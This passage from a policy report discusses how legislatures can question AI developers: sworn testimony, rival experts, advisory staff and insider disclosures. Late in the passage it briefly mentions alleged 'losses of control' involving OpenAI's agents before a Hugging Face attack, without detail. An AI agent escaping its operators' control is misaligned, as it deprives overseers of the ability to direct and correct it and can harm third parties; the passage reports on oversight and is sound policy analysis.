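A better question for the invented biological test would be, "Did any other test of this model give a worse result?" No document can prove that the answer is no. But under oath, the head of testing would have a personal reason not to lie, and might be more likely than the chief executive to know the answer.

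Companies may call the answer a trade secret. Congressional committees generally do not have to accept that as a reason to withhold evidence, and they can hear the evidence in private. But a member who learns something in a closed session cannot easily use it to challenge the company in public.

Rival experts can help a committee that does not know what to ask. The committee could send the developer, a competitor's testing chief and an academic the same question in advance, such as "What result would have convinced you that this model was above the threshold?" If only the developer cannot name one, a lay member has reason to question the test. The Senate's September 2024 hearing on AI made less use of rival experts. Its four witnesses had all held senior roles or worked on safety at Meta, Google or OpenAI, and three had left after disputes or because of concerns about safety or ethics. Their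 accounts of pressure on staff deserve weight, but none of the witnesses had reason to contradict them.

Hearings can also expose gaps in the law, as the California Assembly's did in August 2026 over the Hugging Face attack.

### Who helps them ask

Members often get only a few minutes each to question a witness, so a prepared witness can avoid answering until time runs out. Members need staff who can recognise an evasive answer and write the next question, and legislatures have tried several ways of getting this help.

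| Source of advice | Approximate staff | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995 | 140 permanent staff | Long studies for congressional committees |
| US Government Accountability Office's science team, since 2019 | More than 100 | Technology assessments, and audits of federal programmes |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989 | Two dozen, plus visiting doctoral researchers | Short briefings and help for committees |
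| California's science fellowships, since 2009 | 10 to 15 fellows a year | Scientists who work in legislative offices for a year |

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 as part of wider budget cuts. Its studies often took more than a year, which would be too slow for a model that a company replaces after three months. The Government Accountability Office can demand records from federal agencies but generally not from a private developer with no federal contract. It could still examine the quality of the government's voluntary tests of AI models.

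California's fellows are closest to the members, but they leave after a year, while a company's lobbyists stay. A state that wanted continuity could hire two permanent specialists. If each cost $400,000, as an inspector might, the two would cost less than one moderate audit. They could keep old frameworks, compare answers across hearings and tell a member when a witness had changed the subject, though they could not test a model.

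### What insiders have actually revealed

Insiders have produced some good evidence about AI developers, most of it about conduct. The exit agreements are the clearest case, because anyone could read the contracts. Kokotajlo also told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without the approval of a joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Saunders told the Senate that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models. A legislator could not check that personally, but could ask for the dated record of the fix.

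The open letter of June 2024 warned of dangers as grave as human extinction, but it was less useful as evidence because it gave an overseer little to look up. Insiders are also not neutral, and a dispute about why someone left can obscure what they reported. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case.

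There is no public sign that any OpenAI employee told a regulator about the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack, or about the other losses of control that the Attorney General alleges. Perhaps the staff did not think the events were serious, or somebody did report them in confidence. A state can set up a hotline for very little money, but it is not a reliable source of information because the state cannot control when anyone will call.

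California's Attorney General could test the claim in the yearly report on what employees have disclosed, which is first due in January 2027. The report could count how many disclosures arrived, how many told the state something it did not already know, and how many proved correct. It could also say whether any disclosure about OpenAI's agents arrived before mid-July. From 2028, Illinois could also count how many of the breaches that auditors find had already been reported to an official by an employee. If employees had reported 10 of 20 breaches first, stronger protection for them would clearly be worthwhile. If they had reported none, the state would still need to ask them why, because they might have seen nothing or been afraid to speak.
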